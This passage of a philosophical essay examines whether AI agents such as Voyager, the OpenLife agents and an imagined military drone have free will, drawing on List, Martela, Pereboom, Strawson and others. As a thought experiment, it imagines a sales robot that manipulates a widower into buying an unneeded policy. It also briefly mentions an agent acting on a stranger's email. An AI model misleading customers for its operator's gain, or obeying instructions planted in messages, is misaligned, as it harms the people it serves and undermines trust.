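He also disagrees with writers who connect free will in AI with unpredictability. His friends can predict that he won't order alcohol in a restaurant because they know his preferences, but he still chooses his drink.

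Unpredictability may even count against a system on this test. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it has them makes it "usefully and voluminously predictable". If a machine's supposed goals do not help anyone predict what it does, there is little reason to believe it has them. The lamp that tosses a coin fails the test for this reason.

List applies the same reasoning to people. Dennett described a person as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If being made of such parts does not rule out free will in humans, it can't rule out free will in AI systems either.

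### How Voyager sets itself tasks

*Voyager* (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, presents an agent of the same name that plays Minecraft. Players of the game gather materials such as wood, stone and iron to make tools that let them reach better materials. The game has no fixed objective. Voyager uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which receives text descriptions of the game and controls the character by writing short programs. Each task goes through four stages.

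1. GPT-4 reads a description of the character's situation, including what it carries, what is nearby and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far. It then proposes the next task.
2. The system looks up stored programs that might be useful, and GPT-4 writes a new program for the task.
3. The new program runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages and reports from the game, and revises the program.
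4. Another call to GPT-4 checks whether the character has completed the task. If it has, the system stores the program as a skill. If the task still fails after four rounds of revision, the system moves on to another one.

In one case, GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in the game, and the error message led it to make a wooden axe instead. It also sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game either.

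GPT-4 did not change while Voyager played. Voyager stored what it learned in its library of programs and its record of past tasks, which are its internal state.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. It took an average of 6 rounds to get wooden tools and 21 to get iron tools, while AutoGPT, another agent based on GPT-4, took 92 and 135. Voyager got diamond tools in one of three runs, and AutoGPT never did.

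Chance plays a small part in this. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 to make the tasks more varied. In another test, they replaced GPT-4's proposals with random tasks, which made Voyager less dependent on its surroundings. The number of items it discovered fell by 93 percent, because many tasks are too hard if they come too early.

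### Spitenik and the question of initiative

Martela calls his imagined drone Spitenik. According to Aalto University's press release about his work, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the drone has the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. Suppose an operator orders it to kill a particular man. It learns which road he uses, but finds a checkpoint there and waits for him somewhere else.

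List also imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He uses it to answer the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who objects that machines do not act on their own, because humans initiate, supervise and manage what they do. List accepts that many AI systems act only when prompted, but he compares them to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent while its agency is dormant. A system with long and flexible tasks can act on its own initiative between instructions.

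This is a fair reply to the objection that a system has to wait for a prompt. But an imagined drone can only show what would follow if a machine behaved in a certain way. Nobody can check whether Spitenik's goals predict its behaviour, since its author decides how it behaves. Voyager has played the game, so it is the better test of Martela's view.

### Martela's verdict

Martela distinguishes functional from physical free will. An entity has functional free will if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it has free will. It would have physical free will if its intentions altered physical chains of cause and effect. He claims only functional free will for Voyager and Spitenik, and does not claim that either is conscious. He says the "best (and only viable)" explanation of both is that they have goals, face alternatives and let their intentions guide them.

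**Intentional agency.** Voyager's makers set its overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", in the prompt they used to get tasks from GPT-4. This instruction is input if the agent is the language model alone, but part of the agent's make-up if the agent is the whole system, as List would say. No one gave Voyager its smaller goals, such as making an iron pickaxe at a particular moment. These resulted from its situation, its record and what GPT-4 had learned in training.

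These smaller goals explain much of what Voyager does. If we know it is trying to make an iron pickaxe, we can understand why it digs for ore, builds a furnace and collects fuel. An explanation in terms of the billions of numbers inside GPT-4 would be useless to most people. Engineers can also explain Voyager through the steps of its program, which asks for a task, requests code and checks the result. Those steps explain why Voyager keeps going, but not why it builds a furnace. Martela's argument is therefore stronger for particular actions than for the system as a whole.

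Some philosophers would object to calling such a system an agent. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants AI researchers to reserve the word for something that things can be "up to". It is hard to say whether the pickaxe is up to Voyager. GPT-4 proposed it without human approval, but Voyager could not have decided to stop exploring and sit by a river for the rest of the game, unless sitting there counted as discovering things.

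**Alternative possibilities.** The game's rules and the character's surroundings determine which tasks are feasible, and there are usually several. In a desert, for example, Voyager might collect sand or cactus. McCarthy would ask whether it compares these options. Voyager prompts GPT-4 for one next task rather than a ranking of all possible tasks, so it may compare less than a simple chess program does. List would not regard this as a problem, because he allows an agent's evaluation of its options to be anything from slow deliberation to a quick, instinctive response. People also rarely list their alternatives before a routine task such as making lunch.

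Voyager also does better than the chess program on List's own requirement. The chess program's values and position determine a single move. Several next tasks could serve Voyager's aim of discovering diverse things, so a description of its aim and situation leaves its choice open. But this is partly because the aim is vague, and it would be strange if a programmer could make a chess program freer just by telling it to play interesting chess. In practice, GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1 would nearly always propose the same task if given the same text again.

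Spitenik's alternatives depend on how we imagine the drone. In my version, it can attack now or wait. A soldier with the same orders could also refuse to kill the man, but the example gives no indication that the drone could.

**Causal control.** Voyager does best on this condition. Its current task is a line of text, so a researcher could change "make an iron pickaxe" to "catch a fish" and leave everything else as it was. GPT-4 would then write a different program, and the character would do something else. So the first of List's two statements about control seems true. The second does too, since Voyager made iron tools in all three runs.

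List's definition allows an agent's intentions to have outside causes, so the researcher's ability to change the task does not by itself show that the agent lacks control. If a colleague's email persuades a committee member to vote yes, she still controls her vote because it depends on her intention. Spitenik would likewise control its attack if it acted on its plan and would have acted differently with a different plan. Whether it matters that the drone's makers or operators chose the plan's purpose is a separate question.

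Martela seems right that Voyager meets the three conditions as List words them, although it meets the second less clearly than the others. According to Aalto University, Martela also thinks the result applies broadly to agents people can now build on language models.

### The same check on an agent from 2026

The *OpenLife* agents are a harder case than Voyager because they had no assigned tasks and no game to play. One agent mainly wrote essays, and a goal still explains its behaviour quite well. Someone who assumed in one week that it wanted to write and publish essays would have predicted much of what it did in the next. Its prompt and messages were input, while its notes and memories were internal state. Another agent with the same language model mostly composed music, which suggests that the essay writer had other options.

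There is less evidence about control. A good test would be to change the essay writer's notes to describe a composer and see whether it began to compose. If it did, and if it kept writing essays when researchers changed other things but left the notes alone, its notes would make the difference in List's sense. Masumori and colleagues do not report such a test. The agent that acted on a stranger's email seems to have had less control over what it did, because the email influenced it more than its own goals did, though people fall for such emails too.

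The essay writer therefore meets the three conditions about as well as Voyager does. Its one advantage is that it could rewrite the files describing how it should act, whereas Voyager's overall aim was fixed.

### Whether the observer supplies the goals

People see purposes in many things that have none, so one might suspect that Voyager's goals exist only in the mind of the person watching it. Dennett's version of the test is open to this suspicion because it counts any system that we can usefully explain by its goals as an agent by definition.

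List prefers to treat a successful explanation as evidence of free will. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains how things move. List's view therefore allows that everyone could be wrong about whether a machine has free will, unlike Proudfoot's, on which free will depends on how the machine appears to normal observers.

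We would like an independent check on an AI system's beliefs and goals. List mentions work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found parts of language models that reliably encode the locations of places and the dates of events. He also cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs could be useful to a model that has to predict text, and that whether it has them is largely an empirical question. This work supports attributing beliefs more than it supports attributing goals. Changing Voyager's task text would be a better test for goals, because the result depends on the system and not on the observer.

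List adds that users want explanations they can understand, which gives engineers a reason to build systems with stable goals. People ask, for example, why a self-driving car kept going instead of stopping, and an answer in terms of its goals and options fits the question. This may be good advice for engineers, but it is not evidence that any existing system has goals.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave a language model moral dilemmas at a temperature of 0, then introduced new factors such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter counts a change of answer as a sign that the model responds to reasons, and concludes that deterministic models can have some degree of free will. The argument is compatibilist, so determinism is not a problem for it. But a model that changes its answer under social pressure may just be doing what the latest input suggests. To show that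 it responds to reasons, it would have to change its answer when given good reasons and keep it when given only pressure. Porter also says that models experience psychological discomfort when their answers conflict. A revised answer is not evidence of discomfort, since a spell-checker also corrects inconsistencies.

Martela's explanation may also not remain the only viable one. If researchers learned to explain Voyager's actions through the inner workings of GPT-4, Voyager would lose its functional free will without changing. Proudfoot's definition has the same problem with the π machine. List's later wording is safer here, since people still explain each other's votes by their opinions even though neuroscience has improved.

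### Whether free will needs feeling

Voyager presumably feels nothing when its character dies. List thinks this does not matter, because consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A being that behaved exactly like a person but had no experiences could still meet his conditions, while a being that had experiences but did not choose or control anything would not. Companies are probably not conscious over and above the people who work for them, but List argues that they can also meet the conditions, since economists successfully explain firms as agents that choose between options.

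*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that his conditions describe only functional autonomy. It distinguishes three levels:

1. Functional autonomy is the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without constant human intervention.
2. Strong free will also includes the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of one's values.
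3. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

According to the critique, no current AI system is above the first level, and revising one's ultimate goals requires caring about something, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.

Parts of this critique are unfair to List. It describes him as treating descriptions of goals and choices as convenient summaries that cause nothing, but in his account of control, intentions are the causes that make the difference. It also claims that he equates free will with the kind of consciousness that makes information available for reasoning, though he does not require consciousness of any kind.

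The three levels also fit humans and animals awkwardly. A dog probably has feelings, and things matter to it, but it is doubtful that it revises its ultimate goals in light of its values, which would put it at the same level as a self-driving car. Some people never revise their ultimate goals either, although a defender of the critique could say that they are able to. If feelings separate strong free will from mere autonomy, the ability to revise goals seems to be the wrong test. The *OpenLife* agents could at least rewrite the text that described their aims.

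The better argument is about caring itself. In a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall argue that an agent is free only if things can really matter to it. For anything to matter, the agent must be able to suffer from its bad choices and take satisfaction in its good ones. A robot could behave much like us, weigh its options and reason well without feeling anything, but they think it would not care what it decided and so would not be free.

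Dennett took the opposite view of such robots. He thought they would have what freedom depends on if they could evaluate themselves and respond properly to reasons we gave them, whether or not these abilities amounted to consciousness. Semler (2025) doubts that moral agency requires consciousness, but lists several arguments other philosophers have given for the link. Some argue that intentions require experience, others that understanding and deliberation require it, and others that moral judgements have to feel a certain way.

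I think caring has more to do with what an agent deserves than with whether it controls its actions. Blaming or punishing Voyager would be pointless, since nothing can go well or badly for it, but its task still determines what it does. So the objection works against anyone who says Voyager is responsible, but less well against List, who says responsibility also requires moral understanding.

A practical concern in the critique is that if a company's AI system has free will, the company might blame the system instead of accepting blame itself. Martela gives some grounds for this concern, since Aalto University reports him as saying that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. He adds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. But even a fully responsible agent would not excuse its makers, just as a soldier's free will does not excuse a commander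 who orders the soldier to commit a crime.

### Whether people hold robots and humans to one standard

Surveys can show whether most people think free will requires consciousness. In Shepherd (2014), *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, 179 people recruited online read about Sal, a machine that looks, talks and acts exactly like a human. Some read that machines like Sal really feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things. Sal then finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it.

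Participants used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate the statement that Sal acted of his own free will. The average rating was 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the other. Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no difference.

Two other experiments in the same paper were about a man called Jim, who punches an acquaintance in a bar. In the first, with 166 participants, a neurological defect left Jim without conscious vision on one side, and the acquaintance stood either on that side or where Jim could see him. In the second, with 144 participants, Jim threw the punch either with his normal hand or with one he could not consciously control. Shepherd also varied whether Jim was violent or peaceful.

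| Who acts | Average with consciousness | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent man, sees or does not consciously see the other | 5.64 | 4.17 |
| Peaceful man, sees or does not consciously see the other | 5.06 | 4.21 |
| Violent man, normal or uncontrolled hand | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Peaceful man, normal or uncontrolled hand | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| Machine, conscious or not | 4.98 | 2.97 |

The last row is much like the two above it. People denied free will both to a machine without consciousness and to a man whose hand moved without his conscious control, which suggests that they apply one requirement to both. The comparison is rough, because Jim was conscious in general and Sal was not, and some participants may have thought that the hand acted, not Jim. In the first experiment, 40 of the 99 people who read that Jim could not consciously see his victim still said that he was aware of punching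 him, which may be why the averages there stayed above 4.

Jim's character mattered much less than his consciousness. This is a problem for any compatibilist who thinks free actions are those that express a person's values, at least if the theory is supposed to match what people ordinarily mean by "free".

In the first study by Nahmias and colleagues, 324 students read about either humans or robots that behaved in the same ways. One character cries out when a car door shuts on its hand, another frees a dog's paw from a grate, and a third hesitates between two breakfast cereals. The students rated the robots as having much less free will, with a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, judging by the test statistic and the group sizes. The robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so many students may have been unsure how to answer.

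This does not prove a double standard. The students also thought that the robots had much less feeling and weaker reasoning than the humans, so they may have applied the same requirements to both and concluded that the robots failed them. But nothing in the robots' behaviour justified this conclusion. If people assume that humans have feelings and robots do not, they require proof of feeling only from robots.

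Some of the robots learned from experience, while others came programmed with everything they needed. This made no noticeable difference to the students' answers. Philosophers such as Briegel and Müller care a great deal about whether an agent's behaviour comes from its own history, but the students either did not care or did not take in the few sentences about it.

In the second study, 278 students read either that the robots were conscious or that they only appeared to be. The students attributed more free will to the conscious robots, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, which barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). They did not hold the conscious robots more responsible. Shepherd found a difference of about 2 points on a shorter scale. His effect may have been larger because he also told participants whether the machine consciously deliberated, and deliberation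 is closely connected with choice. He also asked about a single act, whereas Nahmias and colleagues averaged responses to eight statements about the robots in general.

Nahmias and colleagues then looked for what explained their small difference. Students who thought the robots could feel emotions rated them as having more free will, while believing that the robots could experience sounds or smells had no separate effect. Once the analysis took emotions into account, the effect of consciousness fell from 0.31 to almost 0. This fits their view that free agents have to care about things, but supports it only weakly. The margin of error around the remaining effect runs from −0.26 to 0.26, so most of the original difference could still be there. The students also answered all the questions in one questionnaire, so those who found the robots lifelike may have rated them highly on everything.

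There is less evidence from since people began talking to chatbots every day. List cites a 2024 paper by Aníbal Astobiza on whether people believe machines have minds and free will, and reports that the answer was broadly negative.

Surveys like these are a good way to find out what people mean by "free will". If most people think it requires feeling, Martela's announcement that AI has free will is likely to mislead them unless he explains that he is using the term differently. Shepherd accepts that ordinary opinions do not settle which theory is true, but says philosophers who depart from them should justify doing so. List does justify his definition, on the grounds that it fits how courts and social scientists explain behaviour.

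We cannot learn from the surveys whether Voyager or any other system is free. The researchers simply told participants whether the robots were conscious, which nobody can do with a real machine. None of the robot experiments varied whether chance affected the robot's behaviour, so they do not show whether people would think a robot freer if its input did not determine what it did. In an earlier experiment, Shepherd compared deterministic with indeterministic causes and found that determinism lowered people's ratings of free will, but that whether the agent acted consciously had a larger effect.

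## Agents whose goals were set by a maker

Voyager chose to make an iron pickaxe in pursuit of an aim that its makers had set. Any agent could similarly be independent of its present input and act on its own goals, even though someone else decided what those goals would be. This objection to an agent's free will goes further than Lovelace's remark that a machine cannot originate anything, because it applies even to a machine that learns, reasons well and surprises its makers. Philosophers have mostly discussed it through stories about people whom someone else designed or reprogrammed.

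### Diana and Ernie

In a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. The universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state. She works out that a particular arrangement of atoms will form a zygote, or fertilised egg, that grows into a man who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote in a woman called Mary, and it becomes Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie deliberates, judges that a certain action is best, and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

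De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the argument that philosophers base on such stories:

1. Ernie is neither free nor responsible for what he did.
2. Nothing relevant to freedom or responsibility distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are neither free nor responsible.

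This is a problem for compatibilists because Ernie has most of what they require. He deliberates rationally, and his own judgement determines what he does. They can take a "hard line" and say that Ernie is responsible, or a "soft line" and say that Diana's involvement makes a relevant difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, the hard line conflicts with what at least seems intuitively plausible. Compatibilists who take the soft line need to identify a difference beyond the presence of a goddess in the story.

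### Professor Plum's four histories

Derk Pereboom tries to block the soft line by moving in small steps from manipulation to ordinary life. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. No irresistible desire drives him, and he is generally able to respond to moral reasons.

| Case | What makes Plum's reasoning selfish | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that stimulates his brain | Just before he deliberates |
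| 2 | Neuroscientists program him | At the beginning of his life |
| 3 | A selfish society instils the tendency in him | While he grows up |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe | Over his whole life |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no case differs in a relevant way from the next. For instance, it should not matter whether the scientists intervene a few seconds or forty years before the murder. If he is right about every step, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and if determinism is true, no one is responsible for their actions.

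Michael McKenna runs the argument backwards, starting from Case 4. He says that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, and should therefore be undecided about it. If the cases do not differ, the same person should also be undecided about Case 1. Both philosophers use the same steps, so the result depends on whether we are surer about Case 1 or Case 4. Case 4 is more familiar, but McKenna shows only that people might be responsible, which is less than a compatibilist wants to show.

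One can also reject a step in the argument. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that a decision scientists produce in Plum by direct manipulation is not an exercise of his agency at all. This would explain why we excuse him in Case 1, but excusing him in Case 2, where the scientists finished their work decades earlier, probably requires another reason.

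Something a little like Case 1 has happened in laboratories. Fost and Coventry (2013), in *Remaking responsibility*, describe experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the brain influenced which hand people moved, though they insisted that they had chosen freely. This suggests that people can fail to notice when someone else has affected their choice. But the choice of a hand is arbitrary, so the experiments are not evidence that anyone can implant a reason for murder.

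### A robot that sells insurance

Suppose a company builds a robot to sell insurance and trains it to care more about sales than about customers. Two years later, the robot persuades a widower to buy a policy he doesn't need. It considered telling him so, but decided that the sale mattered more.

Pereboom's steps also apply to the robot. The company might have sent it a signal just before the conversation, or trained it to be greedy before delivery. The robot might also have learned greed from the salespeople it worked with, or from a series of events that nobody planned. Robots are normally programmed from the start, which happens to people only in science fiction.

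Unlike Diana, the company did not foresee this particular sale. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, notes that Pereboom's fallible neuroscientists are more like human designers than Diana is. Perfect foresight doesn't seem essential to the objection, since the scientists in Case 2 only give Plum a tendency and rely on circumstances to make him act on it.

It may matter more whether the agent already had a character. In another of Mele's stories, Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and gives her those of a murderer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds to her surprise that the desire fits everything she now values, and kills him. The robot's first training is like Ernie's creation, since neither replaces an earlier character. An update that made an honest robot greedy after years of work would be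 more like what happened to Sally.

Adding chance would not solve the problem. De Marco and Cyr adapt one of Mele's cases, in which psychologists give a woman called Paru the same murderous values as Sally. It is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin brother or fall unconscious. She kills the first. Someone who excuses Sally will find it hard to blame Paru merely because her choice of victim was open. The evidence is better for reprogrammed agents than for agents designed from the start. De Marco and Cyr know of only one such story about a designed agent, and they say it is difficult to make convincing.

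### Nobody chooses where they start

People choose neither their genes nor their upbringing, so if the robot is unfree because others gave it its goals, people may be unfree too. Gudmunsen reports that this is the standard reply in the literature on machine ethics. Galen Strawson's "Basic Argument", in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), takes the point about people to its conclusion. Its central idea is that nothing can be the cause of itself, and it leads to a regress:

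1. People act as they do because of how they are, including their character and values.
2. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for how they are, at least in some crucial mental respects.
3. To be responsible for that, they would have to have chosen it, on the basis of an earlier character.
4. They would have to be responsible for the earlier character too, and so on without end.
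5. Nobody has made infinitely many choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

Suppose a saleswoman is honest because she resolved at twenty to stop lying. She resolved to stop because she was ashamed of herself, and she was ashamed because of how her parents had raised her. A robot's goals trace back to its maker in the same way, but in fewer steps. Even if the robot later rewrote its goals, it would use the old ones to choose the new ones.

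Strawson says that it makes no difference whether determinism is true, because a random event in the saleswoman's childhood is no more her own doing than her genes are. This suggests another explanation of Mele's story, which the philosopher Kristin Mickelson has developed. Ernie may be unfree because he did not create himself, rather than because the universe is deterministic. If so, the story supports scepticism about everyone's free will, and Diana's role is only to make a problem that everyone shares easier to see.

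In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman disputes the requirement of self-creation. He says that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts it. For example, we may judge a thief less harshly after hearing about his childhood, but we also blame cruel people without asking how they became cruel. Strawson is probably right that nobody has ultimate responsibility, but the saleswoman may still control whether she lies today, and most compatibilists care about that kind of control.

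### Neither free, both free, or only one

Fost and Coventry accept that people lack "buck-stopping" freedom, because our choices have causes beyond our control. On this view, a company could recall the greedy robot and an employer could retrain a greedy saleswoman, but neither would deserve to suffer. However, a sceptic about this freedom still has to distinguish a competent adult from someone who cannot make decisions. Fost and Coventry, for example, want to know when a patient is unable to give informed consent to treatment. We can then ask whether a robot has the ability that makes the difference.

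Another response is that both can be free. Harry Frankfurt held that what we are now matters, not how we became that way, and that a manipulator might create a free agent. His view implies that Sally is responsible for killing her neighbour, which many people find hard to believe. McKenna makes this a little easier to accept by pointing to new parents and religious converts, whose values sometimes change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. People don't usually conclude that they are no longer responsible for what they do.

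John Martin Fischer takes a less extreme position. He excuses Plum in Case 1, because the scientists replace Plum's own way of making decisions, but not in Case 2, because they give him the only way of making decisions he ever has. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he replaces Diana with two ordinary parents, John and Mary. Even if they conceive Ernie because they want him to do a certain thing thirty years later, their intention seems irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it. This is a good argument against giving weight to a maker's hopes, but it applies less clearly to a maker's power, since ordinary parents can't select their child's character as Diana can.

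The remaining response is that a designer's intention reduces freedom in a way that causes nobody intended do not. According to Gudmunsen, Robyn Repko Waller argues that a person deserves less blame for an action if someone else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. She makes an exception for people who arranged the intervention themselves, such as a smoker who asks a hypnotist to make her quit. On this view, the company's plan would reduce the robot's responsibility, but the saleswoman's genes would not reduce hers.

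### One robot from a factory and one from a scrapyard

Suppose a storm throws scrap metal together, lightning leaves a pattern in a memory chip, and the result happens to be an exact copy of the insurance robot. The copy would respond as the original would to every customer and to every argument against lying. If the designer's intention matters to responsibility, the original is less responsible than the copy, even though the two have the same goals and internal state.

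De Marco and Cyr describe a human case of the same kind. Natalie is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm, rather than a manipulator, changes her values overnight, and she also kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses both women needs an explanation that doesn't depend on a manipulator. Gudmunsen instead accepts that a manipulator removes a person's autonomy but a storm does not. He compares the storm to the bad luck of being born in Nazi Germany. His position is consistent, but both women lost the same values and gained the same new ones, so it's hard to see why only Natalie still acts autonomously.

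The view that intention matters has some merit. Deery and Nahmias, whose theory Gudmunsen builds on, point out that agents plan and adapt, which tends to make them more reliable causes than natural forces. If the company's first prototype had been too honest, its engineers would have retrained it, but nothing would have corrected the storm's result if it had turned out differently. So the company's aim explains why a greedy robot exists, and nothing comparable explains the robot in the scrapyard.

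But this concerns how the robots came to exist. Once both are working and the company has stopped interfering, each robot's actions depend on its goals to the same extent. If the company instead watched the factory robot and corrected it whenever it became honest, that robot would have less control than the other, because the company would still have power over it. The scrapyard robot would lose the same amount of control if the company took it over.

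A designer's intention matters more for blame. The widower can blame the company for the factory robot, but he has no designer to blame for the scrapyard robot. Some philosophers suspect that our reaction to a manipulator distorts our judgement of the victim, and our reaction to a maker could distort our judgement of a robot in the same way. Makers can also wrong what they make. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that it is manipulative to create artificial people who find their deepest fulfilment in serving us, because this leaves them almost no other life they could want. That could be true even if the servants act freely.

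### Farnsworth's self-producing agent

If it does not matter who made an agent, there may still be a difference of kind between robots and living things. The biologist Keith Farnsworth argues for one in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?* (2017). He lists six requirements for free will:

1. The agent is a self, with a boundary between what it controls and what controls it from outside.
2. More than one option has some chance of happening.
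3. The agent has an internal way of choosing among its options that is not merely random.
4. It generates the options from a model of itself, which predicts what each response would lead to.
5. It evaluates them by a goal that it generates internally.
6. For "deep" free will, it has at least two nested levels of choice and goal.

Farnsworth defines a self as a system that produces its own parts. His basic example is a set of chemical reactions in which the system makes every molecule it needs from raw materials, and each reaction is sped up by a molecule in the system. In the simplest version, molecule A helps to make B and molecule B helps to make A. Living cells do this on a much larger scale. A Mars rover does not produce its own parts, because people gather its materials, assemble it and program it. Farnsworth says that the rover and its design team together seem to meet the requirement,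 but that the rover alone is a tool.

He illustrates nested choice with the controller that lets a bacterium look for sugar. The controller has fixed settings for when to swim and how long to tumble, so it pursues one goal in one way. If it could adjust these settings according to a plan of its own, it would have a second level. The insurance robot might have two levels if it chose its sales pitch to meet a target and chose the target to serve a broader aim.

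Farnsworth thinks robots lack self-production, and with it a goal that comes from the agent itself. He does not think prediction, evaluation or nested choice is very hard for a computer. He relies on List's argument about levels of description for the possibility of several options. He attributes free will to most or all vertebrates and does not think it requires consciousness.

He also presents self-production as an answer to Strawson, since a system that builds itself helps to shape its own form. But he admits that an agent's highest goal, including a human's, always comes from chance, natural selection or design. If natural selection can give people their highest goal without making them unfree, there must be some further reason why a company's design would make a robot unfree.

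Self-production does not seem to be that reason. Suppose the insurance robot and its copies learned to mine metal, build their own parts and repair one another. They would come much closer to meeting the first requirement, but each could still run the same sales program, and it is not obvious why these abilities would give a robot more control over what it tells a widower.

A better argument for the requirement is that an agent that maintains itself has something to gain or lose. Müller and Briegel found it difficult to say what would be good for an artefact. Farnsworth can say that whatever keeps the agent going is good for it. He regards behaviour as purposeful if it makes the agent function better afterwards than random behaviour would. By this test, the robot's sales might serve only the company's purpose, because the company keeps the money. Self-maintenance would give the robot interests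 of its own, but the robot could still be bad at controlling what it does.

Farnsworth at least treats the factory robot and the scrapyard robot alike, since neither produces itself, and allows that people may one day build a robot that does.

### Calì's three differences

The philosopher Cristiano Calì argues in *The cognitive capacity of free will* (2023) that free will is specific to human beings and that AI cannot reproduce it. He says that a machine is not aware of what it is doing, does not decide which activities to perform, and cannot explain why it took one path and not another.

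The lack of awareness is an odd reason for him to give, because he also says that we can discuss the freedom of machines separately from consciousness, and quotes Heisenberg's view that a decision can be free without being conscious. If people can act freely without full awareness, a machine's lack of it doesn't show that the machine isn't free.

The claim about deciding is true of many machines, but it is harder to defend for Voyager or for the language-model agents that chose projects when they had no task. Calì could answer that their prompts and training had already narrowed the choice. That answer would raise the objection about makers again, along with the comparison with upbringing.

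A language model can readily explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. The experiments with magnetic stimulation suggest that people have the same problem. We should want a machine's explanations to be accurate, but we can't demand accuracy only of machines.

Calì also quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who says that engineers could make a machine follow moral values, but that the machine would have no basis for those values and could not construct them independently. Damasio thinks the basis lies in suffering and pleasure. This may be a good reason to doubt that existing machines have values of their own. To rule out such values in all machines, the argument would also have to show that machines can never feel anything, and Calì says only that nobody can reproduce consciousness at present.

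Calì also quotes Luciano Floridi, who holds the people who design, use and control artificial agents responsible for them, even when the agents learn, as we hold owners responsible for their dogs. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay for damage. But a dog's owner is responsible because the dog does not understand what it has done wrong, not because the owner chose its goals. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes too, and this does not mean that the employees lack free will.

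### Gudmunsen's two requirements

Gudmunsen does not rule out artificial moral agents in principle. He thinks a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial agents normally don't meet both conditions at once. He imagines a machine that applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations. It responds to moral reasons, but it always defers to the people whose decisions are in the database. It is like Vermeersch's second schoolgirl, who believes Pythagoras's theorem because her teacher says so.

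The best reply is that children also begin by accepting other people's moral judgements. Some children later reject one of these judgements because it conflicts with others they accept. If a machine could do this, it would no longer simply defer to people, even though all its original examples came from them.

Gudmunsen's broader argument, which is about an action's history, is that an agent does not act autonomously if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what it does. The causal source is the cause most strongly connected with the action across different circumstances. When someone decides to go home, her decision is normally the source, because she would have stayed if she had decided to stay, and no other cause is more strongly connected with what she does. If a kidnapper was going to take her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper's action is the source.

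Unlike Waller, Gudmunsen does not require the other agent to have intended the action. He thinks designers are the causal source of most of what their machines do, and that this is true of every existing designed system, including those produced by ordinary machine learning. Choosing a machine's desires at random from a list would not help much, because the designer would still have written the list. He thinks machines that evolve with little guidance are more likely to be autonomous. He also thinks people are autonomous because they evolved, and parents pass on genes without selecting what their children will do.

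This has awkward results for animals. Gudmunsen says most animals are autonomous because their drives come from evolution. He also says breeders probably designed dogs, though he calls this a borderline case. A wolf that circles its prey would then act autonomously, while a sheepdog that circles sheep might not. Yet the wolf did not choose its drives either, and the sheepdog may adjust its movements to the animals in front of it just as well.

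### Learning after the robot leaves the factory

The idea of a causal source is more useful for asking whether learning reduces a maker's control over an agent. Briegel's door-guarding agent learns from experience what an attacker's arrow means. Suppose that half of makers reward such agents for blocking attackers and half for moving to the other door. Suppose also that half of attackers go where their arrow points and half go the opposite way. Each agent learns from ten rewards and then sees an arrow pointing left.

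Without further information, our uncertainty about the agent's move is one bit. Learning only which reward the maker chose, or only how the attackers behave, does not reduce it, but learning both reduces it to about 0.41 bits. As with the toggling lamp, neither fact alone accounts for the result, so there is no good reason to call the maker the only source of the move. Gudmunsen reports that Deery and Nahmias allow for shared sources and shared responsibility but think such cases are rare. Such cases may be common among agents that learn.

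Gudmunsen could answer that designers adapt to circumstances. A designer who wanted a golf ball to work on the Moon would use a heavier material, so the ball's behaviour would still follow the designer's purpose. This is a good answer about the agent's overall goal, because a maker who wants to stop attackers will get an agent that stops them, whatever the arrows mean. But the maker does not need to know what the arrows mean, and so does not decide whether the agent moves left.

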